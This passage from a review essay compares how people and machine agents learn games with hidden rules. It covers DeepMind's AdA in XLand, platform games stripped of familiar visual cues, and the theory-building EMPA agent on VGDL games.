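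Kumar and colleagues conclude that the difference was due to abstraction. Human descriptions were shorter on average than the lists of positions, and reusable commands made the programs shorter. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could build a library. People and DreamCoder therefore seem to have found some of the same abstractions.

The comparison between human descriptions and lists may favor the descriptions for a reason unrelated to abstraction. The numerical summaries came from a language model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, and such a model may handle ordinary sentences better than strings of coordinates. The results with programs help here because they show a similar pattern without any English text.

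These findings make it plausible that networks trained on large amounts of language would treat rule boards more as people do. There seem to be no published tests of that prediction. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, including a tile-revealing task. For new participants, the training raised the typical probability that the model assigned to their actual choices from about 6% to 15%. That measures how well the model predicts people, not whether it plays better when a board follows a rule.

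No one appears to have repeated the comparison with reasoning models, although researchers have tested such models on video games with unstated rules. The networks in the tile studies were small and learned from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

### Rules that are easy to put into words

If people's advantage depends on compact descriptions, they should find a rule more easily when it takes fewer words to state. *Discovering Hidden Laws in Innovation by Recombination* (Zhao, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 people and no machine agents.

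Their game has 16 crystals, one for each combination of four shapes and four textures. Some pairs combine into a new crystal worth ten times as much as the more valuable of the two, and a hidden law determines which pairs work. Players had 40 actions, which they could spend on combining crystals or cashing them in for points. Each player faced one of three laws:

- Easy to compress: the crystals must have the same shape.
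- Intermediate: circles go with squares and triangles with diamonds, and the textures must differ.
- Hard to compress: the shapes pair up in the same way, but the first crystal's texture must not come before the second's in a fixed order.

The researchers measured compressibility by writing out every working combination in a simple code, then shortening the description as far as possible. The more symbols this saved, the more compressible the law. The first two laws each allow 48 working combinations and the third allows 46, so a player who combines crystals at random succeeds about one time in five under any of them. These similar counts serve much the same purpose as the control boards in the tile studies, because they keep the chance of succeeding by luck nearly constant while the form of the rule changes.

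People earned the most points under the law that was easiest to compress and the fewest under the hardest. The law accounted for 19% of the variation in log points and 22% of the variation in the highest crystal level players made.

The result supports the prediction, but the study used only one law at each level of compressibility. "Same shape" has a short description, and people can also see it at a glance. The hardest law depends on an order of textures that players have little reason to guess. A study would need several laws at each level to tell whether people struggle with long descriptions in general or with unfamiliar relations.

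After the game, players wrote advice for a future player. They wrote most about the intermediate law, although Zhao and colleagues had expected longer messages about laws that were harder to compress. Players who wrote more about the rule tended to have scored more points under that law, but not under the other two. Players under the hardest law wrote more sentences expressing uncertainty. A short message could therefore mean either that the rule took few words to explain or that the player had never found it.

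## XLand: agents trained on many tasks, tested beside people

The agents in the Alchemy and tile studies each learned one kind of game, and most of them missed its underlying rules. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) on a far wider variety of tasks and compared it with 100 people on 30 new ones (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). They concluded that AdA adapts to new tasks as quickly as people do.

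### Objects that turn into other objects

XLand is a simulated 3D world that players see in first person. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the first version, with the goal of competent play across many games rather than improvement over repeated attempts. Bauer and colleagues later added hidden rules inspired by Alchemy.

A task combines a terrain, some objects and a goal, such as holding a black cube. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls in black, purple or yellow. The designers' "production rules" each have a condition and a result. For example, a rule may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come within a metre of each other. Other conditions depend on whether objects touch, a player holds one, or one is in view of another.

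A program generates each task by picking a goal and adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to make the objects the goal requires. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something essential. Finally, it hides some or all of the rules. The player may know only that a rule exists, or may see it with an object or the condition blanked out. The program can generate at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

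A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state. Players earn reward while the goal is met, so a quicker solution earns more. An episode consists of k trials of the same task, and only the last trial counts towards the reported score.

### How the team trained AdA

AdA is a transformer with 353 million parameters and a memory of 1,800 time steps, or four minutes of play. The team cleared this memory between episodes but not between trials. Training episodes had one to six trials, so AdA could earn more reward by using what it had observed in earlier trials. During testing its weights stayed fixed, so it could retain what it learned about a new task only in its memory. A recurrent network that could not look back at stored observations failed to adapt in this way.

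The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, most of them too easy or too hard to be useful. The researchers therefore trained AdA on an archive of 1,000 tasks on which its reward predictions were least accurate. They measured the errors in the last trial, because large errors in earlier trials may only mean that the agent is exploring. As AdA improved, new tasks replaced old ones, and the tasks in the archive gradually got harder. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

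The team also trained a smaller network first to serve as AdA's teacher. For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by matching the teacher's choices, a technique called distillation. In a related experiment, a large network without a teacher did worse than a network with less than a tenth as many transformer parameters.

Larger networks helped most when agents had several trials. Going from the smallest network to the largest raised the median score from 0.49 to about 0.65 with one trial and from 0.77 to 0.95 with thirteen, according to values read from the team's charts in the blog post *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*. The benefit depended on varied training. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks above a certain size did worse.

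AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator when given one trial, and on 72% when given thirteen. A score of 1 is roughly the best result of a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

### One task over three trials

In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. There are two hidden rules. One turns a certain pair of objects into the black cube when they touch, and the other makes a different pair vanish. One object belongs to both pairs.

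Suppose the objects are A, B and C, and that touching A to B makes the cube, while touching B to C makes both vanish. A player who brings B and C together in the first trial can no longer make the cube and earns nothing in that trial. All three objects return in the second trial, and the player now knows to keep B and C apart, so they touch A to B and earn reward for the rest of the trial. By the third trial the player knows both rules and can take a shorter route to hold the cube for longer.

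In Bauer and colleagues' example, AdA reached a dead end in its first trial and scored 0. It scored 13 in the second trial and 16 in the third, after 40 seconds of experience with the task.

Success on one task could still come from a habit that happens to suit it. To rule this out, Bauer and colleagues built four "Same Signature" tasks with the same terrain, objects and number of hidden rules. The tasks look identical at the start, and a player can tell them apart only by experimenting.

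### A hundred players and thirty tasks

The team recruited the human players from an internal crowdsourcing pool and paid them for their time. The players first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which taught them the controls and how production rules work. Their first trial of a test task was therefore not fully first-run play, because they already knew the kind of game.

The researchers designed the 30 test tasks by hand to be intuitive to people, since randomly generated tasks can be hard to understand. Each person played one episode of every task, and the number of trials in an episode varied from task to task (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). People can't clear their memories as AdA can, so nobody repeated a task with a different number of trials. Each person played the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart. Technical failures removed 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes,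 leaving an average of 19.3 people for each combination of task and number of trials.

| | People | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Practice before the test | 23 tasks | 100 billion steps, with tasks from a pool of 25 billion |
| View of the world | 800 × 600 pixels | 72 × 96 pixels |
| Goal and visible rules | On screen, with unlimited reading time before each trial | As coded numbers at every step |
| Episodes per task and number of trials | 17 or more | 50 |

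Bauer and colleagues divided each last-trial reward by the best reward that a copy of AdA fine-tuned on these tasks earned, then took the median over all 30 tasks. Both medians rose with the number of trials. They plot the medians but don't give the values.

People played over a network, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also rescaled the results for people and AdA separately. In the preprint, they divided each group's scores by its own maximum, and in the published version they also subtracted its minimum. AdA's rescaled curve lies above the human one, which the team interprets to mean that AdA improves at least as fast as people do.

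This kind of rescaling can make a player who stops improving early look like a fast learner. Suppose one player scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 over three trials, and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing each score by that player's maximum gives 80%, 100% and 100% for the first player, and 50%, 75% and 100% for the second. The first player now appears to learn faster, despite never scoring higher than the second. The rescaled curves therefore need to be read alongside the original ones.

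AdA never trained on the 30 tasks, but the researchers used scores on their hand-made tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent. This may have given AdA a small advantage over the human players.

### Where people and AdA did better

People and AdA both improved with more trials on most of the tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (preprint, 2023) reports that AdA improved at least as steeply as people did, especially over the first few trials.

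People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The player has to push them with a third object instead. Tasks that need a tool like this were extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA still failed after the researchers put a successful human demonstration in its memory, although demonstrations helped it on some other tasks.

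AdA did better than people on a version of Small Workstation with all the rules visible. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau, where a clumsy push can send one over the edge. The preprint attributes people's failure to the difficult controls, and lag probably made the task harder. The result is therefore weak evidence about who was better at working out rules.

The preprint also describes a limit on how AdA explores. A player with eight trials can sacrifice points on the first to learn something useful for the rest, but this has no benefit when there is only one trial. AdA received the number of remaining trials as an input, yet its first-trial scores were almost the same whether it had one trial or eight. The researchers suggest that not sacrificing the first trial may be the best strategy in XLand, or that their training discouraged sacrifices by rewarding every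 trial and giving later rewards less weight. The preprint has no matching analysis of the human players, so it is unclear whether they planned further ahead.

### How to count AdA's training

People and AdA had equal numbers of trials on each test task, which makes this comparison fairer than the Atari one. But most of AdA's experience came before the test. It trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of continuous play at 7.5 steps a second, and its teacher trained for roughly another 105 years. The human players' test trials took about 20 to 75 minutes in total, depending on task length.

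*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) introduces a simpler grid version of XLand for researchers with less computing power, and treats the original method's computing requirements as a major limitation.

People also arrive with a lifetime of experience. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 20 years and has spent much of that time handling objects and learning what they do. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives some support to the idea that earlier experience can explain fast learning. Its meta-trained transformer often went straight to a reward in a new environment after finding it once, as rodents do in water mazes, while standard reinforcement-learning agents given the same data did worse. So earlier training can enable learning from a single exposure, although rodents may acquire the ability differently.

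The reply is right that a person's experience before the test can't count as zero, but comparing 420 years with 20 leaves out what the experience was about. AdA had trained only in XLand, and the test tasks recombined shapes, colours and conditions it had met many times. Apart from the 23 practice tasks, people had to rely on experience from outside XLand. Chollet's definition takes into account how far a new task is from earlier experience, so by that definition people did something harder even where they and AdA improved equally fast.

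AdA's result is strong evidence that meta-training on enough varied tasks can produce human-like speed of adaptation within a family of tasks, but weak evidence about adaptation outside that family. Spacer Tool suggests that AdA's ability declined quickly outside it, but this is only one task. A better test would put AdA and people in a different game that neither had practised. Other researchers have removed familiar cues from games, which helps to show how much people's earlier experience contributes.

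### Meta-trained agents since AdA

In the several years since AdA, researchers have changed both the training data and the way agents adapt. *Vintix II* (2026) belongs to a line of work that trains transformers on recorded play from several domains instead of having them generate all their own experience. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts part of its memory while it plays, using gradient descent, the usual method for training a network. Its gains were especially strong on families of simulated robot tasks that it had not trained on. This is closer to the test that AdA lacked.

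Other researchers have applied the same kind of training to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model over several attempts at each task and had it write reflections between them. This improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) extended the approach to games with several players and reported good results against unfamiliar opponents. These gains are relative to other training methods, so they don't show how the agents compare with people.

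Like AdA, most of these language agents adapt without changing their weights. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) points out that what they learn stays in the model's input or in an external memory.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tested it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. These games differ from one another much more than XLand's tasks do. But the model's pretraining text almost certainly included descriptions of Mastermind, so the game was not entirely new to the model even though it was left out of meta-training. This makes the model's earlier experience even harder to count than that of AdA, which was trained entirely in XLand.

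## What people already know: games stripped of familiar cues

Bauer and colleagues could count AdA's training in years of play, but they couldn't measure what their human players had learned before the experiment. Researchers can test whether such knowledge matters by redrawing a game so that the knowledge no longer helps. If people then play much more slowly, part of their usual speed came from what they already knew.

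### One platform game, ten versions

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game to study what players already know. The player's character has to fetch a key and reach a door at the top of the screen, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The game resets if the character dies.

The researchers then made nine altered versions with the same underlying structure. A separate group of 120 people recruited online played each version. They knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, within 30 minutes. They had never seen the game, but they could die and restart as often as they liked, so this is a looser test than giving new players a single attempt.

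| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings hidden: objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed: dangers look like coins and ice cream, the key and door like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden: plain blocks again, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
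| Platforms disguised: empty space has similar textures to platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Similarity removed: as in the row above, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Screen turned 90°, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
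| All the visual cues above hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

People evidently worked out the goal from the pictures. Nearly everyone who played the original fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did so. Misleading pictures slowed people down even more than uninformative ones.

With all the visual cues hidden, people explored almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. On average, people took 11 times as long as in the original game. This average probably leaves out the people who quit, in which case the real slowdown was larger.

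### Which knowledge mattered most

Dubey and colleagues rank the expectation that distinct objects are worth investigating as the most important kind of visual knowledge, followed by the expectation that similar things behave alike. Knowing what particular objects mean and which surfaces can be walked on or climbed comes next, and knowing how to operate a ladder comes last.

"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" points out that infants acquire the knowledge people use in these games in roughly the order of its importance to players. Babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They don't recognise individual objects quickly, or distinguish a safe step from a drop, until about 18 months or later. This suggests that people's speed at learning new games depends most on very general expectations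 that they acquire early.

The playing times support that ranking less clearly than they seem to, because some versions build on others. The version with hidden objects also hides their meanings, and the version without similarity also disguises the platforms. Hiding meanings multiplies the playing time by 2.4, and adding decoys multiplies it by a further 1.8. Disguising the platforms multiplies it by 2.6, and removing similarity by a further 1.6. By these ratios, the more specific knowledge matters more. In added minutes, the four steps are fairly close, at 2.5, 3.4, 2.9 and 2.9. The experiment shows that each kind of knowledge helps, but their order of importance depends on whether one compares ratios or added minutes.

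### The same disguises for a learning agent

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent on similarly disguised games. The agent earned extra reward for exploring, and it played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding meanings, hiding objects and disguising platforms made no significant difference to how long the agent took. Removing similarity nearly doubled the number of steps, probably because the agent's convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat matching patterns alike.

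Each result is an average over five successful training runs, with failed runs left out. With so few runs, the test could have missed modest effects, but it still makes visual clutter an unlikely explanation for the large effects on people.

The smaller game also gives a rough estimate of how much familiar pictures contributed to the gap between people and the agent. Forty people finished it with about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and what they were for. The agent needed about 4 million actions for either version, about 1,300 times as many as people in the first and 600 times as many in the second.

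No one played the smaller game with every cue hidden. If hiding the cues slowed people down 11-fold, as it did in the full game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as they would. But people would still have a working visual system and know that things fall, what arrow keys usually do and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the full game, they themselves struggled to finish it, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

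Many newer agents have prior knowledge too. *VideoGameBench* (2025) compares how vision-language models use what they learned in pretraining with how people use prior knowledge in games. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied the method of Dubey and colleagues to a system in which a vision-language model selects the recorded experience that an agent learns from again. The researchers changed only the pictures the model saw, for example by drawing keys as lava. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, although its own view of the game stayed the same. *TextAtari* (2025) includes a similar test that removes familiar game terms from the text that language models read.

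### When familiar objects don't help

An earlier experiment with the Atari game Frostbite found no such effect in people. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that new players could see that something was there but not what it was. These players averaged 417 points in their first episode, against 356 for people who saw the normal game, a difference that was not significant.

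The 95% confidence intervals extend about 200 points either side of each average, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The water, ice floes and igloos also remained recognisable. A simpler reason the two studies might disagree is that knowledge of particular objects helps only when the designer has followed the usual conventions. In the platform game, keys open doors and spikes kill, as players would expect, but in Frostbite birds push the player around, which people would not guess from knowing about real birds.

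Information about the game itself helped a great deal. People who read the original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first episode, and people who watched 86 seconds of competent play averaged 1,144. Players who had neither needed about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points.

### Advice from earlier players

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) studied how much people gain from a short written message. They used ten games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a compact notation that defines small grid games by their object types, interaction rules and win conditions. Players saw only coloured squares, so they couldn't tell from an object's appearance what it did. But the instructions listed possible ways to win and lose, and everyone first played a tutorial game.

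Each game had four levels. Players had 15 lives per game, but the main results cover only the first ten. In the group that received no advice, 40 people played five games each. Colas and colleagues report that the median participant solved nine of the ten games within ten lives. No one played more than five games, so this must mean that for nine of the ten games, the typical player of that game solved it.

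The typical player's results don't show how widely people differ. In Relational, players push objects together to create new ones. A quarter of players (roughly five of about 20) tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the researchers' computer model, but 40% (roughly eight) failed to complete even two levels. In Avoid George, a game that requires fast planning, the typical player completed no levels, while the model completed all four.

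The model keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and updates them using both its experience and any advice:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a candidate set of rules, E is what has happened in the game and L is the message. P(T) is higher for sets with fewer rules. To calculate P(E | T), the model simulates the game under those rules and checks how often the observed events occur. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that message. For example, a warning to avoid yellow raises the probability of rules under which yellow is deadly.

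This model also has a lot of built-in knowledge, because its candidates use the same vocabulary of object types and interactions that defines the games. A deep reinforcement-learning agent without that knowledge completed no levels in ten lives. A version of the model given the true rules solved most games in its first life, so the model lost most of its later lives while learning the rules.

After each game, players wrote advice for the next person. Another 40 people received one of these messages before each game and could reread it as they played. With these messages, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. Advice helped most when the rules were obscure and least when the game depended on quick reactions. Messages from the model helped people about as much as messages from other people.

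About 11% of the human messages contained errors. One person read a false warning that the green squares in Avoid George were dangerous and avoided them completely for the first three episodes, as did the model after a similar warning. Other players touched them about five times in that period.

### Judging a game before the first move

People can also work out a good deal about a new game by thinking. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 board games in which two players place pieces on a grid, usually to make a line. The games resemble noughts and crosses but have different board sizes, turn orders and winning conditions. Before playing, 238 people read the rules of some games and estimated how likely each was to end in a draw or a win for the first player.

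For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, and people's estimates tracked it fairly well (R² = 0.62, where 1 is a perfect fit). A simple model matched people's estimates more closely. It simulates about six games between players who look only one move ahead and try to extend their own lines and block their opponent's. Its R² was 0.81, close to the limit of 0.82 set by inconsistency in people's answers. A model that searched about five moves ahead reached only 0.65, and one that moved at random reached 0.47.

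Another 246 people judged how much fun the games would be. Three features of the model's simulated games explained most of the predictable variation in the ratings: how balanced a game was, how much it rewarded thinking and how long it lasted.

When 302 people then played some of the games for the first time, the one-move model explained their choices best in 37 of 41 games. It did worse on a few unusual ones, such as those where a player who completes a line loses.

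The study shows how much people can work out before making a move, but it doesn't test structure learning, because these players knew the rules. The games were also new examples of a familiar type, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, so people could draw on what they knew about making and blocking lines.

### Who learns an abstract rule

Adults differ in prior knowledge and in their ability to learn a new rule. In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) taught a Sudoku technique to 271 adults with no apparent experience of the puzzle. The task was to find the digit that belonged in a marked cell by showing that it couldn't go anywhere else in that row or column. Participants worked through one example, then 25 practice puzzles with explanations of their mistakes, and finally 64 test puzzles.

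Only 88 of the 271 participants learned the technique reliably during practice. Most of the others narrowed the answer down to two digits and guessed. The researchers estimate that just over half of the successful learners were using a correct strategy by the third practice puzzle, and 94% by the tenth. New digits made no noticeable difference to them, but switching from rows to columns, or the reverse, slowed them by about a quarter at first. Because most participants either mastered the technique or kept guessing, the moderately good average across the whole group would not represent most of them.

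In an earlier version of the study, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network on the same kind of puzzle. It needed 300 different puzzles, shown tens of thousands of times in total, and still failed every test puzzle with new digits. The researchers then built some knowledge into the network by changing its design to treat all digits alike. The new version handled new digits and needed only 25 different puzzles, but it still had to see puzzles about 40,000 times.

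Success was more closely related to the subjects people had studied than to their years of education. Years of education explained about 3% of the variation in the number of puzzles solved. Adding whether people had taken high-school algebra and geometry raised this to 17%. Of the 40 people who had taken neither subject, none learned the technique during practice, though about 13 would have at the overall rate.

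This is a correlation based on people's own reports. Mathematics courses may teach people to follow and extend a chain of reasoning, or people who already do this well may take more of these courses. Nam and McClelland suggest that education and reasoning ability reinforce each other.

### Learning, or a well-stocked mind?

An adult baseline changes greatly with what people know, which is the best argument that it measures knowledge. People take 2 minutes or 20 to finish the same platform game, depending on how it looks. A short message from a stranger nearly halves the number of attempts they need. An agent that loses to people may be worse at learning, or it may just know less about things like keys and ladders.

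Whether an agent explores as well as people can depend on the people's age. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how adults, children aged 8 to 12 and several agents explored Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The human players had up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. Adults did better than children on four of five measures of exploration. An agent trained from scratch to seek novelty matched the children on every measure except map coverage, but did worse than the adults on all five.

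Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may have poorer expectations about which actions will work. But the children took only about half as many actions as the adults, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The agent had a million training steps.

The best argument that the baseline measures learning is that players don't already know how each game works. Nobody starts out knowing that birds push the player in Frostbite, or which coloured squares combine in Relational. People have to learn this by playing, and most do so within minutes. In their later work on theory-based agents, Tsividis and colleagues point out that even young children have the general expectations about objects that the researchers built into their agent. Any learner needs some expectations like these to generalise from a few examples, so it makes sense to count them as part of human learning ability.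 ARC-AGI-3 similarly limits its games to this kind of core knowledge.

The second argument is convincing for general expectations that all players share, but it doesn't cover recognizing a key or having studied geometry. An adult baseline is best understood as how fast people with a particular background learn a particular game. Testing people and agents on both the normal and the disguised version would show how much each relies on familiar cues, although the disguise wouldn't remove the more general knowledge.

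Prior knowledge can also lower the baseline. Dubey and colleagues made another simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

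## Small video games with unstated rules: people, a theory-building agent and reasoning models

Two larger studies compared people with machines on colour-only VGDL games like those of Colas and colleagues. One compared 300 people with an agent that explicitly works out a game's rules. The other compared 32 people in a brain scanner with eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act.

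### One game, written out

VGDL dates from *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* (Schaul, 2013). A designer draws each level as a text map, in which every character stands for an object, and writes the rules separately. Schaul's main example is a simplified version of the adventure game *The Legend of Zelda*. Its map contains the player, a key, a goal, three monsters and walls. These are the main rules:

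| Part | VGDL line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Object types | `avatar > ShootAvatar stype=sword` | The player can strike with a sword |
| | `key > Immovable` | The key stays where it is |
| | `goal > Immovable` | So does the goal |
| | `monster > RandomNPC cooldown=4` | Monsters move at random, once every four steps |
| Interactions | `movable wall > stepBack` | Nothing can walk through walls |
| | `nokey goal > stepBack` | A player without the key can't enter the goal |
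| | `key avatar > killSprite` | The key disappears when the player touches it |
| | `nokey key > transformTo stype=withkey` | The player now has the key |
| | `goal withkey > killSprite` | The goal disappears when a player with the key touches it |
| | `monster sword > killSprite` | The sword kills monsters |
| | `avatar monster > killSprite` | Monsters kill the player |
| End of the game | `SpriteCounter stype=goal win=True` | The player wins when no goal is left |
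| | `SpriteCounter stype=avatar win=False` | The player loses when the avatar is gone |

In each interaction, the effect applies to the object named first. The order is easy to get wrong. In *Game Generation via Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhao and Liu (2024) asked three language models for a maze game, and the models typically wrote a rule that removed the player, rather than the goal, when the two met.

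The rules in the table are the game's latent structure. A person playing the colour-only version sees a grid of squares and has to discover which one they control, which ones kill them, and that touching the green square does nothing until they have touched the orange one.

VGDL gives researchers an exact record of the rules, as Alchemy does, but for many different games. In *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, Perez-Liebana counts 200 games by July 2019, and a designer can make another by changing a line or two. He admits it is hard to make VGDL games that people find truly fun. That could matter for a human baseline, since bored players may stop trying.

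### Three hundred people and ninety games

Tsividis and colleagues began with 27 games, 17 from a VGDL competition for AI programs and 10 of their own. They then made variants by changing the objects, their behaviour or the ways to win and lose. In one variant of Zelda, the player needs three keys, and in another, elves carry the key and the door and run away. The result was 90 games with four to six levels each.

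Each of the 300 participants played six games, no two of which were variants of the same game, and 20 people played each game. They knew which keys to use and that they should try to figure out how each game worked. They had to complete a level before moving on, but could restart it, or give up the game after several minutes without progress. The researchers assigned colours at random for each player and excluded any game that a participant remembered playing before.

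Players could restart, so this was not strictly first-run play. However, the researchers counted every action from the beginning, so failed attempts lowered a player's score. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes.

### How EMPA works out a game

The agent's name, EMPA, stands for Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent. It receives a list of objects and positions instead of a picture.

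EMPA considers possible VGDL descriptions of the game. A game with only ten types of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, and EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely. As it plays, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, much as Colas and colleagues' model did, but using only its own experience. It can't check so many descriptions one by one, so it splits the problem into three parts: how each type of object moves by itself, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game.

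Suppose an object moves one square to the right three times in a row. An object that always moves right would certainly do this, while one that is equally likely to stay still or move in any of four directions at each step would do it with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If these are the only two possibilities and they were equally likely at the start, the probability that the object always moves right is 125/126, or about 99%, after these three moves.

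EMPA needs even less evidence to learn what happens when objects touch, because it assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. A single collision largely determines what it concludes about how those two types of object affect each other. If a later collision contradicts the rule, EMPA adds a condition, for example that a door blocks players unless they have a key.

This assumption also determines how EMPA explores. EMPA learns most from contacts between types of object that it has not yet seen touch, so it makes each of these contacts a goal and plans a route to it, even a long one. When EMPA picks something up, it tests its contacts again, because a key might also protect it from monsters or let it walk through walls. It also tries to remove every object of a type, since that may end the game.

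EMPA plans by using the most probable description as a simulator and searching through imagined sequences of actions. Most of these games give little or no reward before the end, so EMPA also scores partial progress. If the player wins by collecting all the diamonds, collecting one counts as progress, and so does moving closer to one. EMPA skips imagined states that contain nothing new, and it replans when its own position or that of a nearby danger differs from what it predicted.

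Tsividis and colleagues describe how EMPA, the theory-building agent, learned to play Zelda. It first watched the spiders until it could predict their movements. After several dozen steps it had learned that walls block movement and spiders kill. After a few hundred steps it picked up the key, then tested everything again. About a hundred steps later it had found that the key's only effect was that touching the door now won the level. In the next level it could plan a winning route immediately, although it still investigated new kinds of object.

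### How closely EMPA matched people

Tsividis and colleagues scored players on learning efficiency, which combines how much of a game a player completes with how quickly. EMPA's score was between one-tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games. It was higher than people's in about two-thirds of the games and lower in about a third.

This definition of a match is generous. An agent that takes 900 steps to finish a game still counts as matching people who finish it in 100. The results are therefore stronger evidence that EMPA learns about as fast as people across the whole collection than that it does in any one game.

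The deep reinforcement-learning agents were much further from human efficiency. Double DQN (DDQN), a refined version of the DQN program that learned Atari games, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people in 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient in 22. A later refinement, Rainbow, did no better on average. In Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as did the median person. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and did not solve the others within a million.

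These agents are still exploring at random when most people have finished the game, so they had little chance of matching human players. The researchers say they included the agents to measure the value of human-like knowledge, not as serious accounts of how people learn.

The team also tested EMPA with parts removed. With random exploration in place of its exploration goals, EMPA failed in many games, because a player acting at random rarely fetches a key and then opens a door. Without its scores for partial progress, or without skipping repetitive states, it could not complete even one level of some games. But none of these tests weakened EMPA's inference, so they don't show how much its success depends on Bayesian updating rather than on exploration and planning.

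Two players can have similar scores but behave differently, so the researchers also compared routes. People and EMPA took short, direct paths to particular objects, first to find out what the objects did and later to win. DDQN wandered, or spent long periods in one part of the board.

For 78 games, the team also sorted objects by their value to the player and measured the share of time players spent touching each kind. EMPA's pattern was closer to people's than DDQN's, especially in slow games where only the player moves. People and EMPA typically touched deadly objects a few times, while DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

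After finding one way to win, people usually kept using it, while EMPA sometimes looked for others. People also occasionally overlooked useful actions, and EMPA could make quick, precise moves that most people did not attempt.

EMPA also had several advantages. The researchers told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls, and its candidate rules were written in the same language as the games. The game waited for EMPA to choose each action but kept running while people thought. The planner had up to 24 hours of computing time per game.

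Tsividis and colleagues reply that EMPA could easily learn to identify the walls and its own character. Its built-in candidate rules are a bigger advantage, because VGDL's list of possible interactions is much more specific than a child's expectations about objects. EMPA shows that a player with this kind of knowledge can learn as quickly as people. It is weaker evidence that people learn in the same way, because a player with different knowledge might need a similar number of steps. Reasoning models are a useful comparison because nobody built the rules of VGDL into them.

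### Eight reasoning models

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, analysed brain scans of people learning VGDL games. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, reused those recordings and gave the same games to eight reasoning models: five Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters and three DeepSeek models. In earlier work, *Language and Experience*, an older language model had limited success on such games.

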